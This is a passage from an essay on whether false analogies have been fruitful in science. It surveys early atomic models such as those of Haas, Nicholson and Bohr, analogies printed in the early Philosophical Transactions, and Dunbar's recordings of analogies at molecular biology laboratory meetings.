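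The physics blog Skulls in the Stars collects several more in *The gallery of failed atomic models, 1903-1913* (2008). Philipp Lenard found that a material's power to absorb electrons depends almost entirely on its mass, and concluded in 1903 that all atoms consist of the same units. His unit, the dynamid, was a positive and a negative charge bound together. Hydrogen had one dynamid and helium had four. He did not explain what bound the charges, and nobody observed the positive one separating from the negative one. In 1910 Johannes Stark built atoms from "archions", positive particles that were tiny bar magnets and joined end to end in a closed loop. Electrons near the joints held the loop together. The archion resembles what physicists later called the proton, but the loop of magnets proved unfruitful.

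The Swiss physicist Walter Ritz also used magnets. In 1908 he showed that an electron moving in the field of small magnets laid in a line could give Balmer's formula. Physicists dropped the magnets and kept his combination principle, the rule that adding or subtracting the frequencies of two spectral lines often gives the frequency of a third.

Three British physicists published variations in 1906. Lord Rayleigh treated Thomson's electrons as a continuous fluid and calculated how it would vibrate, but the frequencies did not match hydrogen's. James Jeans suggested that the electron itself had vibrating parts. George Schott proposed that it was slowly expanding, and believed that this would also explain gravitation. None of these models survived, but Rayleigh and Jeans saw what was missing. Rayleigh remarked that atoms with orbiting electrons ought to differ from one another, whereas hydrogen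 atoms all emit the same light. Jeans observed that no combination of the particles' charges and masses has the dimensions of a frequency, so the theory needed some further quantity.

That quantity turned out to be Planck's constant. In 1900 Max Planck had explained the radiation from hot bodies by assuming that an oscillator of frequency ν can hold energy only in multiples of *h*ν. Arthur Haas, a young Austrian, brought *h* into the atom in 1910. He put one electron on the surface of a Thomson sphere of radius *a* and set its potential energy, *e*²/*a*, equal to *h* times its orbital frequency. With the ordinary balance of forces this gives

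*a* = *h*²/(4π²*me*²)

where *m* and *e* are the electron's mass and charge. The formula is still the standard measure of the hydrogen atom's size. The wrong picture did no harm because a uniform sphere attracts a charge at its surface exactly as if all the sphere's own charge were at the centre. When Haas presented the idea in Vienna during carnival, a physicist in the audience called it a carnival joke.

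Rutherford inferred the nucleus from an experiment in his Manchester laboratory, where Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are much heavier than electrons, at thin metal foil and found that a few came almost straight back. Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, attributed such deflections to a strong electric field inside the atom and calculated that its source had to be a charge concentrated in a very small space.

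### Bohr's result

In the first of his three papers, Bohr (1913), in *On the constitution of atoms and molecules*, started from Rutherford's nucleus. He assumed that an electron can circle it only in certain orbits, and that while it does so it does not radiate. The permitted orbits are those in which the angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) is a whole multiple of *h*/2π. Ordinary mechanics then gives the energy of the *n*th orbit of hydrogen as

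*E*ₙ = −2π²*me*⁴/(*n*²*h*²)

An electron that jumps from a higher orbit to a lower one gives off light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by *h*. For jumps that end in the second orbit,

ν = (2π²*me*⁴/*h*³)(1/2² − 1/*n*²)

which is Balmer's formula with the unexplained *R* replaced by constants that physicists had measured for other purposes. Bohr's figures gave 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, about 6 per cent below the measured 3.29 × 10¹⁵. Arnold Sommerfeld, a leading theorist in Munich, told him that he was sceptical of atomic models in general but that calculating this constant was "undoubtedly a great feat", as Kragh (2010), in *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*, reports.

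The theory's most impressive test came from spectral lines that seemed to contradict it. Edward Pickering had found a series of them in starlight, and Alfred Fowler had produced similar ones in the laboratory. Spectroscopists assigned the lines to hydrogen, but they fitted Balmer's formula only with half-integers, and Bohr's theory allowed only whole numbers. Bohr noticed that doubling the half-integers and multiplying *R* by four gives the same frequencies, and four is the factor his theory requires for a nucleus with twice hydrogen's charge. He concluded that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons.

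Fowler objected that the measured ratio was not exactly four. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas in ordinary mechanics the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. The heavier helium nucleus moves less than hydrogen's, which makes the ratio 4.00162, compared with the measured value of 4.0016. Spectroscopists then found the lines in helium carefully purified of hydrogen. In late 1914 Evan Evans, in Manchester, looked for more helium lines, which Bohr had predicted close to the ordinary hydrogen ones. Evans regarded this as a decisive test and found the lines where Bohr had predicted.

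### What failed and what lasted

Bohr's theory failed for ordinary helium, which has both its electrons. Fowler noted in 1913 that Bohr had not explained its lines, and according to Kragh nobody did until quantum mechanics replaced the orbits. Jeans raised another difficulty the same year, the Zeeman effect, in which a magnetic field splits spectral lines. By 1916 Sommerfeld and Peter Debye could derive the simplest pattern, a split into three, from quantised orbits. Many lines split in other ways, and physicists could explain this anomalous Zeeman effect only after they introduced electron spin in 1925. Those who proposed spin also relied on a false picture, of the electron as a small ball turning on its axis.

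Some of the theory was false even for hydrogen. Bohr gave the electron in the lowest orbit an angular momentum of *h*/2π, but in quantum mechanics the electron's orbital angular momentum in the ground state is zero.

Survivorship bias can operate within a single work as well as between works. Bohr's three papers ran to 71 pages, but Kragh notes that most modern reprints contain only the first, the one that succeeded. The second arranged the electrons of larger atoms in flat rings, and the third described molecules such as water and methane, with chemical bonds made of electrons revolving between the nuclei. Bohr had worked out most of this before he thought about spectra.

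Physicists later gave up the orbits but kept the first paper's assumptions that atoms have stationary states, each with a definite energy, and that the frequency of their light corresponds to the difference between two such energies. Another argument in the same paper led to Bohr's later correspondence principle, by which quantum results must approach classical ones for very large orbits. That principle helped Werner Heisenberg toward quantum mechanics. Kragh judges that quantum mechanics grew out of Bohr's theory only by negating essential parts of it, including the definite orbits.

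### Did the solar system do any work?

People commonly describe this atom as a miniature solar system. CERN's *Atomic flashback* introduces the 1913 papers that way. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that Rutherford, following Nagaoka, had conceived of the atom as a miniature solar system (quoted on the website Science-Education-Research).

There is little evidence that Rutherford based his atom on the solar system. *Atomic Modeling* (2011) quotes his remark that the atom's stability, which would depend on how its parts moved, "need not be considered at this stage". *The planetary model of the atom* (Hon, 2013) finds that he refrained from endorsing any planetary scheme. Rutherford cited Nagaoka's atom, and the blog Skulls in the Stars suggests that it inspired him, but the citation shows only that he knew of the paper when he wrote his own. He did borrow some mathematics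 from astronomy. An alpha particle repelled by a nucleus follows a hyperbola, like a comet that passes the sun once and never returns. The hyperbola helped him calculate the scattering, but it doesn't describe how the electrons move.

Hon also finds no explicit planetary analogy in Bohr's 1913 paper, although Bohr called the electron's path an orbit. In *Constitution and Model*, Hon and Goldstein (2014) argue that he took the orbits from Thomson and avoided the word "model" for his own theory because he wanted to describe the real constitution of atoms. This fits Heilbron's account, in which Bohr was applying Thomson's methods to Rutherford's atom in the summer of 1912 and discovered that its electron rings would tear themselves apart. He needed a new rule to hold them together, and he took it from Planck.

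Bohr openly relied on an analogy with Planck's oscillators. He required the electron's kinetic energy to be a fixed multiple of its orbital frequency, much as Planck had tied an oscillator's energy to its frequency. To find the multiple, he imagined a nucleus capturing a distant electron. The electron's orbital frequency rises from zero to *f* during the capture, so he supposed that it emits *n* quanta at the average frequency, *f*/2. This leads to the right energies, but the picture is wrong because Bohr's electron, unlike an oscillator, does not emit light at the frequency of its own motion. When Einstein heard that the frequency of the light did not depend on that of the electron, he called it an enormous achievement. Bohr soon dismissed the derivations based on Planck's oscillators as misleading.

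The planetary analogy also has something in its favor. Bohr calculated his orbits with the mechanics of astronomy, and the correction that won over Fowler is one astronomers make for a sun and its planet. Someone who did not take the orbits literally would have had less reason to make it. But the correction follows from the mechanics of any two bodies that attract each other, and it still applies in quantum mechanics, where there are no orbits.

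The planetary comparison was most clearly useful later, in Sommerfeld's work. In 1915 he gave a fully planetary account of the atom based on Kepler's laws, with elliptical as well as circular orbits. When he allowed for relativity, the ellipses slowly turned, as Mercury's orbit does, and each energy level split into several close together. His formula for the resulting fine structure of hydrogen's spectral lines agreed with measurement, and Paul Dirac's quantum theory of the electron reproduced it in 1928 without elliptical orbits.

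By his Nobel lecture of 1922, Bohr had accepted the comparison, with a reservation similar to Rayleigh's. In a passage quoted in *How to Conceive the Atom* (2023), he explained that the length of the year depends on how the solar system happened to form as well as on the masses of the sun and the earth. An atom's properties cannot depend on its history in this way, or atoms of the same element would differ. Historians disagree about how literally he meant the orbits by then. Hon reads the lecture as describing an essentially planetary atom. Kragh's *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013) cites an argument that Bohr had regarded the orbits as merely formal since March 1922.

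Rutherford seems to have taken only some mathematics from the solar system analogy. Bohr took a little from it, and Sommerfeld a good deal. The usual story dates Sommerfeld's analogy too early, to 1911 or 1913. Duhem made a similar complaint about models that get credit for theories they were added to later. Bohr's atom is still a good example of a fruitful false analogy, but the analogy that best fits the evidence is the one with Planck's oscillators.

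### Nicholson's imaginary elements

John William Nicholson, a Cambridge mathematician, is the hardest case to score. In 1911 he proposed that the chemical elements are compounds of simpler ones that exist in the stars. Each of these primary atoms was a single ring of electrons around a small positive sphere, whereas Thomson had placed his rings inside the sphere. "Coronium" had two electrons, "nebulium" four and "protofluorine" five, while the atom with three was hydrogen or a component of it.

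Nicholson calculated how a ring would vibrate at right angles to its plane and compared the frequencies with unidentified lines in astronomical spectra. Nebulium accounted for ten lines from nebulae to within 1 part in 10,000, and coronium and protofluorine for fourteen lines from the sun's corona to within 1 part in 1,000. He also calculated atomic weights. The weights of nebulium and protofluorine added up to 3.99, so he took helium to be a compound of the two. A much longer formula gave radium a weight of 226.8, compared with a measured 226.4.

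None of these elements exists. The nebular lines come mostly from ionised oxygen, and the coronal lines from iron and other metals that have lost many electrons. Nicholson's rings were also unstable, because vibrations within the plane, which he had ignored, tear a ring apart. Heilbron reports that when someone asked Nicholson in 1912 how his atoms could produce series of lines such as Balmer's, he replied that they could not. He persisted, and *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) describes a 1918 paper in which he used fourteen pages of mathematics to find a weight of 1.31 for nebulium. His 1911 rule had implied about 1.63.

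Nicholson's best agreement with observation was hundreds of times closer than Bohr's first value for the Rydberg constant. But Nicholson set each ring's orbital frequency to fit the observed lines, while Bohr calculated *R* from constants he could not adjust. A close numerical match is weak evidence for an analogy when its author chose numbers to produce the match.

Yet Nicholson also correctly linked *h* to angular momentum. He divided the energy of the protofluorine ring by its orbital frequency and got almost exactly 25*h*. For a ring that had lost one electron, he got 22*h*. This ratio is proportional to angular momentum, so he proposed that an atom's angular momentum can change only in jumps. *Quantization of the Atom plus Attempting to Answer Heilbron & Kuhn* (2013) calls this link arguably his greatest contribution to quantum physics.

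Bohr read Nicholson's work around Christmas 1912 and was worried by it. He had met Nicholson in Cambridge and thought one of his papers on metals "perfectly crazy", but Nicholson had published a nuclear atom that used Planck's constant before Bohr published his own. Bohr decided that Nicholson's theory described atoms while they radiate and his own described their final, settled state. Heilbron thinks this compromise prepared Bohr to accept a numbered series of states above the lowest one. A few weeks later the spectroscopist Hans Hansen drew his attention to Balmer's formula, which Bohr could explain using these states.

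Bohr may also have taken the angular momentum from Nicholson, but this is less certain. Bohr's own rule from the previous summer concerned energy and frequency, and Heilbron leaves open whether Bohr tried Nicholson's rule and found that it gave the wrong Rydberg constant. Nicholson's steps were fractions of *h*/π, whereas Bohr needed whole multiples of *h*/2π. But Bohr wrote in a later paper, *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, that Nicholson was the first to point out the possible importance of angular momentum.

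The table applies two rules to eight atomic models. The strict rule counts an analogy as fruitful only if it produced a result about atoms that physicists could keep without correcting it. The generous rule also counts ideas that someone else had to correct and ideas that the analogy may have suggested. Nicholson's analogy counts as fruitful only under the generous rule. The table omits Perrin's model because he never pursued it, and Rutherford's because he inferred the nucleus from an experiment.

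| Model | Modelled on | What lasted | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenard, 1903 | Bound pairs of charges | Nothing | No | No |
| Thomson, 1904 | Floating magnets | Estimate of the number of electrons | Yes | Yes |
| Nagaoka, 1904 | Saturn's rings | Nothing clearly traceable to it | No | No |
| Ritz, 1908 | A line of magnets | Combination principle, which the magnets may have suggested | No | Yes |
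| Haas, 1910 | Thomson's atom, Planck's oscillators | Formula for the size of hydrogen | Yes | Yes |
| Stark, 1910 | A loop of magnets | Nothing | No | No |
| Nicholson, 1911–12 | Thomson's rings | Quantised angular momentum, after correction | No | Yes |
| Bohr, 1913 | Planck's oscillators, orbits | Energy levels, formula for the Rydberg constant | Yes | Yes |

Three of the eight models (38 per cent) pass the strict rule. Also counting Nicholson's raises the share to 50 per cent, and applying the generous rule to all eight raises it to 63 per cent. Adding the three models of 1906, none of which passes either rule, lowers these figures to 27, 36 and 45 per cent.

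The choice of list matters about as much as the choice of rule. The gallery at Skulls in the Stars presents seven failed models and then Bohr's as the winner. It omits Ritz, Haas and Nicholson, whose models failed as pictures of the atom but came closest to contributing something lasting. Whichever rule is used, only Thomson's and Bohr's models pass, which is two of eight, or 25 per cent. A collection of failures meant to correct the textbooks can also be biased, because partial successes don't fit accounts of either success or failure.

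## Analogies in the Philosophical Transactions, 1665 to 1780

Most of the ether and atomic models came from well-known physicists. A fairer list would also include forgotten people. Gingras and Guay (2011) compiled something close to such a list in *The Uses of Analogies in Seventeenth and Eighteenth Century Science*. They used the digital archive JSTOR to search for every word beginning with "analog" in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal of the Royal Society of London, from its first issue in 1665 to about 1780. The journal carried papers by Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley, but also letters from surgeons, physicians and collectors on subjects from comets to snails.

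### What the search found

The word appears 615 times in 358 documents, about 6 per cent of the papers and reviews of the period. Two thirds of these documents contain it only once. *Analogical reasoning in 17th and 18th century science*, a poster by the same researchers, Guay and Gingras, gives the share by decade. It stayed between 4 and 10 per cent until 1770, reached 13 per cent in the 1770s and peaked at 56 per cent in the 1850s. One explanation they suggest for the rise is that earlier authors were wary of the word because of its use in occult writing.

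Gingras and Guay set aside 23 documents, most of them in Latin, because they had no reliable translations. They sorted the other 335 by what the analogy was for. Some documents use analogy in more than one way, so there are 430 uses in total. Six of the seven categories are practical, and the seventh consists of comments on analogy itself.

| Use | Documents | Share of uses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
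| Classification | 141 | 32% | Alcohol is a thin kind of essential oil (1694) |
| Prediction | 97 | 22% | Jupiter's moons move as ours does (1666) |
| Illustration | 78 | 18% | Cartilage sits on bone as florets sit on the base of a flower (1743) |
| Proportion | 76 | 17% | A giant's height can be worked out from one of his bones (1700) |
| Comment on analogy | 14 | 3% | Analogy often misleads (1748) |
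| Concrete model | 13 | 3% | A ball wound with thread shows the fibres in a whale's lens (1704) |
| General principle | 11 | 3% | Nature is uniform, so a few experiments are enough (1738) |

Of the 335 documents, 14 (about 4 per cent) comment on analogy, and most of those warn against it. The naturalist Turberville Needham wrote in 1748 that reasoning by analogy is "but too apt to lead us into Mistakes". He thought that people find an unexplained phenomenon painful and most easily relieve the discomfort by classing it with something they already know. Needham used analogies all the same, and Gingras and Guay found no author who rejected them altogether. The critics objected to analogy as proof (evidential use) but accepted it as a source of suggestions (heuristic use). Samuel Horsley did not keep to this distinction in 1775, when he called it highly improbable that the Moon changes the weather,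 partly because no plausible analogy supported the idea.

Only some of the 430 uses should count towards a base rate of fruitful analogies. An anatomist who compares cartilage to a flower wants the reader to picture it and is making no claim about cartilage that could prove fruitful. If ten of the analogies in the journal proved fruitful, that would be 10 per cent of the predictions, 4 per cent of the predictions and classifications together, and 2 per cent of all uses.

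### From a count of words to a rate of success

Gingras and Guay aimed to describe how people used analogies and did not rate the outcomes. Their figures could therefore serve as the denominator of a base rate, but they don't include the numerator.

The denominator is also incomplete, because the search missed authors who wrote that one thing "is like" another without using the word "analogy". Gingras and Guay checked a sample of papers containing "is like" or "compare" and found no new kinds of use. This supports their categories, but it doesn't show that the analogies they missed succeeded as often as the ones they found. If authors before 1780 did avoid the word for fear of sounding like occultists, they may have avoided it most for their boldest comparisons.

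The search also covered only what the Royal Society printed. A notice in the volume of its *Philosophical Transactions* for 1751 and 1752 mentions a committee appointed to direct publication, and analogies that researchers abandoned during their experiments never reached a committee. Manuscripts in the Society's archive of letters read at its meetings might fill part of this gap. One is *Sur les coleurs engendres par le frottement des surfaces planes et transparentes*, a 1751 letter by Mazeas on the colours that appear when flat transparent surfaces rub together. A historian could compare such manuscripts with the printed volumes to see what the Society left out.

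Even so, this filter is much weaker than the one that produces textbook examples. The Society usually printed a conjecture within a few years, long before anybody could know whether it would lead to anything, so sterile analogies also had a reasonable chance of being printed. In the earlier calculation, *a*/*b* should therefore be far closer to 1 for a journal than for a list of famous cases.

### Scoring the examples by hand

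Gingras and Guay quote dozens of passages, and tracing what became of the analogies in some of them shows what scoring analogies would involve. They chose the passages to illustrate their categories, so a tally of the outcomes would not be representative of the journal or of analogies in general.

The clearest success is the analogy between lightning and electric sparks. Benjamin Franklin had argued from their resemblance that they were the same thing, and in 1752 several Frenchmen set out to test his claim. The abbé Guillaume Mazeas reported the results to London in *Letters of the Abbé Mazeas*, translated by James Parsons. Thomas-François Dalibard put up a pointed iron bar 40 feet high on an insulating base in a garden at Marly. On 10 May a storm cloud passed over, and the observers drew sparks from the bar. Eight days later a colleague repeated the experiment in Paris with a 99-foot bar.

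Someone scoring the analogy between lightning and electricity in early June might have reached a different verdict. During a violent storm on 7 June, most of the natural philosophers in Paris tried the experiment, and Mazeas heard that none of them succeeded. Some decided that it was false. Others blamed the rain, which had soaked the cakes of resin under their bars. At Saint-Germain, Louis-Guillaume Le Monnier used a glass tube in place of the resin and got shocks strong enough to hurt. The analogy led directly to the experiment, but lightning really is electrical, so the case can't show that false analogies are fruitful.

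Mazeas believed that vapours of salts and sulphur make up thunder, and by analogy he proposed to make an artificial thundercloud. He would let iron pyrites and similar substances, such as sea salt with sulphuric acid, ferment in a large glass vessel, then hang a wire in the vapour to see whether it electrified an iron bar. Gingras and Guay quote the proposal but not the outcome, which follows in the same letter. Mazeas tried the experiment and saw signs of electricity "so doubtful, that I do not mention them", before other work took him away from it. Storm clouds in fact get their charge mainly from colliding ice particles. The failure is recorded only because Mazeas added a few sentences about it to a letter on another subject.

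The doubtful comet shows why a scorer should go back to the original texts. The German astronomer Johann Jacob Zimmermann had a position for the comet of 1680 on 16 November. Assuming that it moved five degrees a day, he worked out where it should have been on the 14th. Gingras and Guay describe this as a wrong prediction. They quote from *An Account of Four Books*, a 1683 review of works by Du Verney, Perault and others, which reports the calculation without mentioning any error. The anonymous reviewer mocks Zimmermann only for forecasting war, famine and plague from the signs of the zodiac that the comet had crossed.

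The same review contains a success that Gingras and Guay do not mention. A comet had appeared in the morning sky in November, and what looked like another in the evening sky in December. Giovanni Domenico Cassini, one of the leading astronomers of the day, thought they were two comets. Zimmermann thought they were one, apparently because the motion was regular. According to RocketSTEM's *Comet of the Week*, Newton also believed there were two until observations by John Flamsteed and Halley persuaded him otherwise.

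The analogy between the vessels of leaves and those of animals is harder to judge. In *An Account of the Veins and Arteries of Leaves*, Nicholls described removing the pulp from apple and cherry leaves in 1730 and finding that each fibre was double, forming two separate networks. This suggested the veins and arteries of animals, but he saw "no probable Means of guessing" which network was which. By 1805 Knight was describing at least three kinds of tube in the leaf, one of which appeared to carry watery sap. Botanists now distinguish xylem, which brings water into the leaf, from phloem, which takes sugar out. Plants therefore do have separate vessels for different fluids, but they have no heart and no blood-like circulation, and it isn't clear that Nicholls's two networks correspond to xylem and phloem.

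A 1699 review of Christiaan Huygens's *Cosmotheoros* made two claims that have to be judged separately. The first was that the stars resemble the sun, so they probably have planets. The second was that those planets probably have plants, animals and rational observers of the heavens. Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars since the 1990s, but they have not confirmed life on any of them.

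The table adds seven more of the quoted examples to these five.

| Analogy and date | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moons of Jupiter and Saturn with our Moon, 1666 | They do not spin as planets do | Partly right |
| A comet's steady daily motion, 1683 | Its position two days earlier | Not tested in the review |
| Giant's Causeway with other regular stones, 1694 | It has a natural cause | Right |
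| Stars with the sun, 1699 | They have inhabited planets | Planets right, life unknown |
| Leaf fibres with blood vessels, 1730 | Leaves have arteries and veins | Partly right |
| Laurel-water poisoning with epilepsy, 1731 | Both act on the body in the same way | Wrong |
| Sunspots with the zodiacal light, 1734 | Spots are matter that has settled out of the light | Wrong |
| Lightning with electric sparks, 1752 | Lightning is electrical | Right |
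| Fermenting vapours with storm clouds, 1752 | They will electrify a bar | Not borne out |
| Blurred planets with a coin under ruffled water, 1753 | Moving air blurs the image | Right |
| Nerve ganglia with the brain, 1764 | They govern involuntary movements | Partly right |
| Stars with fires, 1767 | Whiter stars are brighter in themselves | Partly right |

Three of the twelve analogies are right, or 25 per cent. Another five, including Huygens's planets, are partly right, which brings the total to eight, or 67 per cent.

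Many of the verdicts are debatable. Like our moon, the large moons of Jupiter and Saturn keep one face toward their planet, but to do so they must rotate once per orbit, so a literal judge would mark the 1666 prediction wrong. James Short was right in 1753 that disturbed air blurs a telescope's view, but he blamed floating particles rather than the air's uneven density. John Michell's rule of 1767 holds for most stars but fails badly for red giants, which are both red and very bright.

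An analogy can yield a correct prediction without being fruitful. Huygens was right that other stars have planets, but astronomers found them by measuring the wobble or dimming of stars, and would have done so without him. Lightning is the only case where the sources show that the analogy led to an experiment and that others built on the result.

The categories also complicate the choice of which documents to score. Gingras and Guay put lightning under classification, the comet under proportion and the artificial thundercloud under models, so scoring only the 97 documents labelled as predictions would miss the best success and one of the plainest failures. Scoring all 335 documents, or a random sample of them, would avoid this.

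### Alchemists and the rules of a period

A rate from this journal would describe people who broadly shared an idea of what a good analogy was. Gentner and Jeziorski, the psychologists whose work on judging analogies came up earlier, argue that European scholars changed their minds about this between roughly 1570 and 1640. They list six rules that scientists now follow without stating them. Two are the familiar preferences for relations over appearances and for connected systems over scattered matches. The other four are:

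- Each object in the source matches exactly one object in the target.
- Extra associations between source and target add nothing.
- An analogy should not mix several sources together.
- Likeness between two things is no sign that one acts on the other.

Their model of good practice is a comparison by the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who in 1824 likened heat passing through an engine to water going over a fall. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the drop. Carnot matched these to the amount of heat and the difference in temperature. He noted that the power of falling water is exactly proportional to the height, and asked whether the same holds for heat. The comparison follows all six rules, but it was false. Carnot treated heat as a fluid that can't be created or destroyed, and experiments in the 1840s showed that heat and work turn into each other. His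 main conclusions about engines survived, so this is another fruitful false analogy.

Alchemists broke the rules freely. One manuscript compares an egg to the four elements and then to the parts of a seed, and in the second comparison both the white and the yolk stand for the flesh. When some alchemists replaced the four elements with three principles, they kept the egg and divided it into three parts. They also matched each planet with a metal and a colour, for reasons that varied from planet to planet. The Sun went with gold and yellow because all three look alike. Saturn went with black because Saturn was the lord of death, death resembles night, and night is black. Saturn also went with lead because the planet moves slowly and lead is heavy.

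Some writers drew conclusions about substances from their chemical signs. The sign for gold was a circle, which stood for perfection. The sign for copper was the same circle with a cross added, and the cross stood for something corrosive. Herman Boerhaave inferred that copper is "intimately Gold" mixed with a corrosive impurity.

Francis Bacon complained in 1605 that Paracelsus and the alchemists had stretched the comparison between man and the universe by claiming that every star and mineral had a counterpart in the body. Johannes Kepler, who loved analogies, wrote in 1608 that symbols prove nothing unless one can show how the things compared are really connected.

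If Gentner and Jeziorski are right, the base rate of fruitful analogies depends on the rules of the period, because loose rules allow far more comparisons. Suppose that a careful researcher pursues 20 analogies and an alchemist pursues 500, and that each ends up with two lasting results. Their success rates are 10 per cent and 0.4 per cent, although they have discovered the same amount. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to credit the alchemist with some lasting results, since alchemy did produce many useful compounds, dyes and alloys. It is unknown how many of these came from analogies and how many from long hours at the furnace.

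The evidence for the change is thin. Gentner and Jeziorski compare a small number of texts that they chose themselves, and they took much of the alchemical material from modern histories. Their examples of sound practice, Carnot and Robert Boyle, were exceptional scientists, so the choice of people may explain part of the contrast. They concede that alchemists deliberately wrote obscurely to protect their secrets and wanted to purify the soul as well as understand metals, and that anyone who knows little about a subject has to rely on surface likeness. They still think that the alchemists' many-to-one matches and faith in symbols point to different rules for analogy. Boerhaave's reading of the sign for copper also doesn't fit the dates, since he published it in 1727, nearly ninety years after the change was supposedly complete.

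The *Philosophical Transactions* cannot settle the matter, because its first issue appeared 25 years after the period in which the rules are supposed to have changed. A comparison would need a similar search of alchemical books from before 1570, with outcomes scored the same way.

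## Analogies recorded in laboratories and design teams

Even a journal as open as the early *Philosophical Transactions* left out the analogies that researchers dropped before they wrote anything up. To collect those, an observer has to be present while researchers talk. *How scientists think*, by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, describes a year he spent in four molecular biology laboratories at a large American university, recording conversations before anyone knew which remarks would matter.

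### A year in four laboratories

Dunbar approached six internationally known scientists and chose four of their laboratories, one each working on the immune system, bacteria, parasites and HIV. He found that the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed, and that their notebooks and papers showed this less accurately than the weekly laboratory meetings did. At these meetings one member presents recent work, and the others question it, suggest experiments and propose different explanations. They have to reason aloud to be understood, so a tape recorder catches much of their thinking.

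Dunbar followed projects that had just started or were about to start. Of the four he followed in the immunology laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one had made little progress by the end of the year. Neither he nor the scientists had foreseen the discoveries. Dunbar considered past success when choosing laboratories, but a project's outcome could not affect whether he recorded it.

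Two coders independently went through 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted an analogy whenever a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another. They did not count a bare remark that X is like Y. They found 99 analogies, about six per meeting, and sorted them by purpose and by where the comparison came from.

| Purpose | Same organism | Another organism | Outside biology | Total |
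|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| Fix an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 | 99 |

Only two of the 99 were distant analogies, whose source lies in a different field from the target, and both were used to explain. In one, a scientist warned colleagues not to overinterpret a faint result from the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. The scientist argued that if the reaction is repeated a billion times, something will come out right by chance, just as a monkey will eventually type Shakespeare. Dunbar found two more distant analogies elsewhere in his recordings, also used to explain.

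The hypotheses came mostly from other organisms. The scientists often found the comparison by looking for *homology*, which here means a close similarity between the sequences of two genes. For example, a scientist who has sequenced a malaria gene can search a database for genes that resemble it. If the search turns up a clam gene whose function is known, the scientist can guess that the malaria gene does the same job, and can also borrow the clam researchers' methods. Homology supplied 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms. Seventeen of these concerned experimental methods, 10 biological mechanisms and 4 problems with methods.

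The other 26 came largely from general knowledge of how organisms work. For example, a scientist might reason that if the bacterium *E. coli* splices a protein at a certain site, the organism under study might do so too. Of the 40 analogies within one organism, 31 drew on a particular case the scientist remembered, usually an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

A near analogy can rest on more than surface likeness. Dunbar and Blanchette (2001), in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, report that scientists at laboratory meetings frequently matched underlying structure, whereas people in many psychology experiments recall things that look alike on the surface. Homology also provides a known reason for a likeness to carry over, which most analogies lack, because similar genes often descend from a common ancestor and keep their function. Kepler had asked for this kind of connection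 when he complained that symbols prove nothing.

Dunbar recorded the purpose of each analogy but did not trace each one to an outcome. His counts therefore give a better denominator for a base rate than the *Philosophical Transactions* does, but no numerator. He does describe how the projects went. The parasite laboratory produced 31 of the analogies, and all four projects he followed there led to important publications. The bacteria laboratory produced 30, but one of its two projects missed its main goal and the other made minimal progress. The HIV laboratory produced only 13, but it was developing a promising new model of the virus. Four laboratories are too few to establish much, but in these the number of analogies did not track success.

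Surprising results were another source of ideas in the recordings. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker looked at four meetings of the immunology laboratory and found 18 experimental results that had surprised the scientists. Twelve of them led someone to propose a new hypothesis. Surprises and analogies are hard to compare fairly as sources of ideas, because scientists often use an analogy to make sense of a surprise.

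### What the scientists forgot

Dunbar happened to be taping when one of the discoveries took place. A postdoctoral researcher was studying an autoimmune disease in hamsters. The same disease in rabbits had long served as a model for a human disease, so the project relied on analogies from the start. (Dunbar disguised the names of the diseases to protect the laboratory.) The researcher expected immune cells that cause disease in the heart to go to the heart, and those that cause disease in the joints to go to the joints. Instead he found both kinds in both places.

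The director asked what the two kinds of cell had in common. The researcher answered with an analogy to a colleague's experiments, and others joined in. The group had assumed that a single mechanism brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there, but by the end they had proposed two separate ones. One member applied the idea to the human disease, and the group adjusted it to fit. Everyone realised what had happened and shouted with excitement. All the analogies in the discussion came from biology.

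One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the researcher how he had made the discovery. The researcher never mentioned the analogies from the meeting or his colleagues' part in the reasoning. Other scientists also rarely remembered the analogies from their own meetings when interviewed, although Dunbar gives no percentage. He compares such analogies to scaffolding, which people discard once they have built the new idea.

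If the researcher's story is typical, a near analogy can help to produce a discovery and leave no trace in anyone's memory, notebook or paper. The earlier calculation left out this possibility because it treated fruitful analogies as the ones people remember. The historical record would then lose useful near analogies as well as failures, and give a misleading idea of which kind scientists depend on. As an invented example, suppose that scientists make 98 near analogies and 2 distant ones, and that later accounts preserve 2 of the near ones and 1 of the distant ones. A historian relying on those accounts would conclude that a third of scientists' analogies are distant, when the true share is 2 per cent.

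Dunbar suspected that scientists also add distant analogies to the record after a discovery, to explain the new idea to an audience, even though those analogies had no part in the discovery. This was a conjecture, because he was still checking the scientists' publications for such analogies when he wrote. Duhem made much the same complaint about mechanical models.

Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, compare several studies of where people's analogies come from. Psychologists drew similar shares of their analogies from outside psychology at laboratory meetings (19 per cent) and at more formal talks (23 per cent). However, they tended to use outside analogies to explain things to colleagues and inside ones to identify problems. In newspaper articles about politics, written for the general public, the outside share was 77 per cent. Outside analogies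 seem to be more common when the audience does not share the speaker's expertise. If so, a popular history of science is a poor guide to which analogies scientists used while they were working.

### Kekulé's snake

Dunbar gives two examples of distant analogies whose role in a discovery is doubtful, the solar-system atom and August Kekulé's snake. In 1865 Kekulé, a German chemist, proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene, a compound of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, form a closed chain. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, he said the idea had come to him while he was dozing by the fire in Ghent, probably early in 1862. He saw long rows of atoms twisting like snakes, and one of the snakes seized its own tail. By his account, he woke at once and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences.

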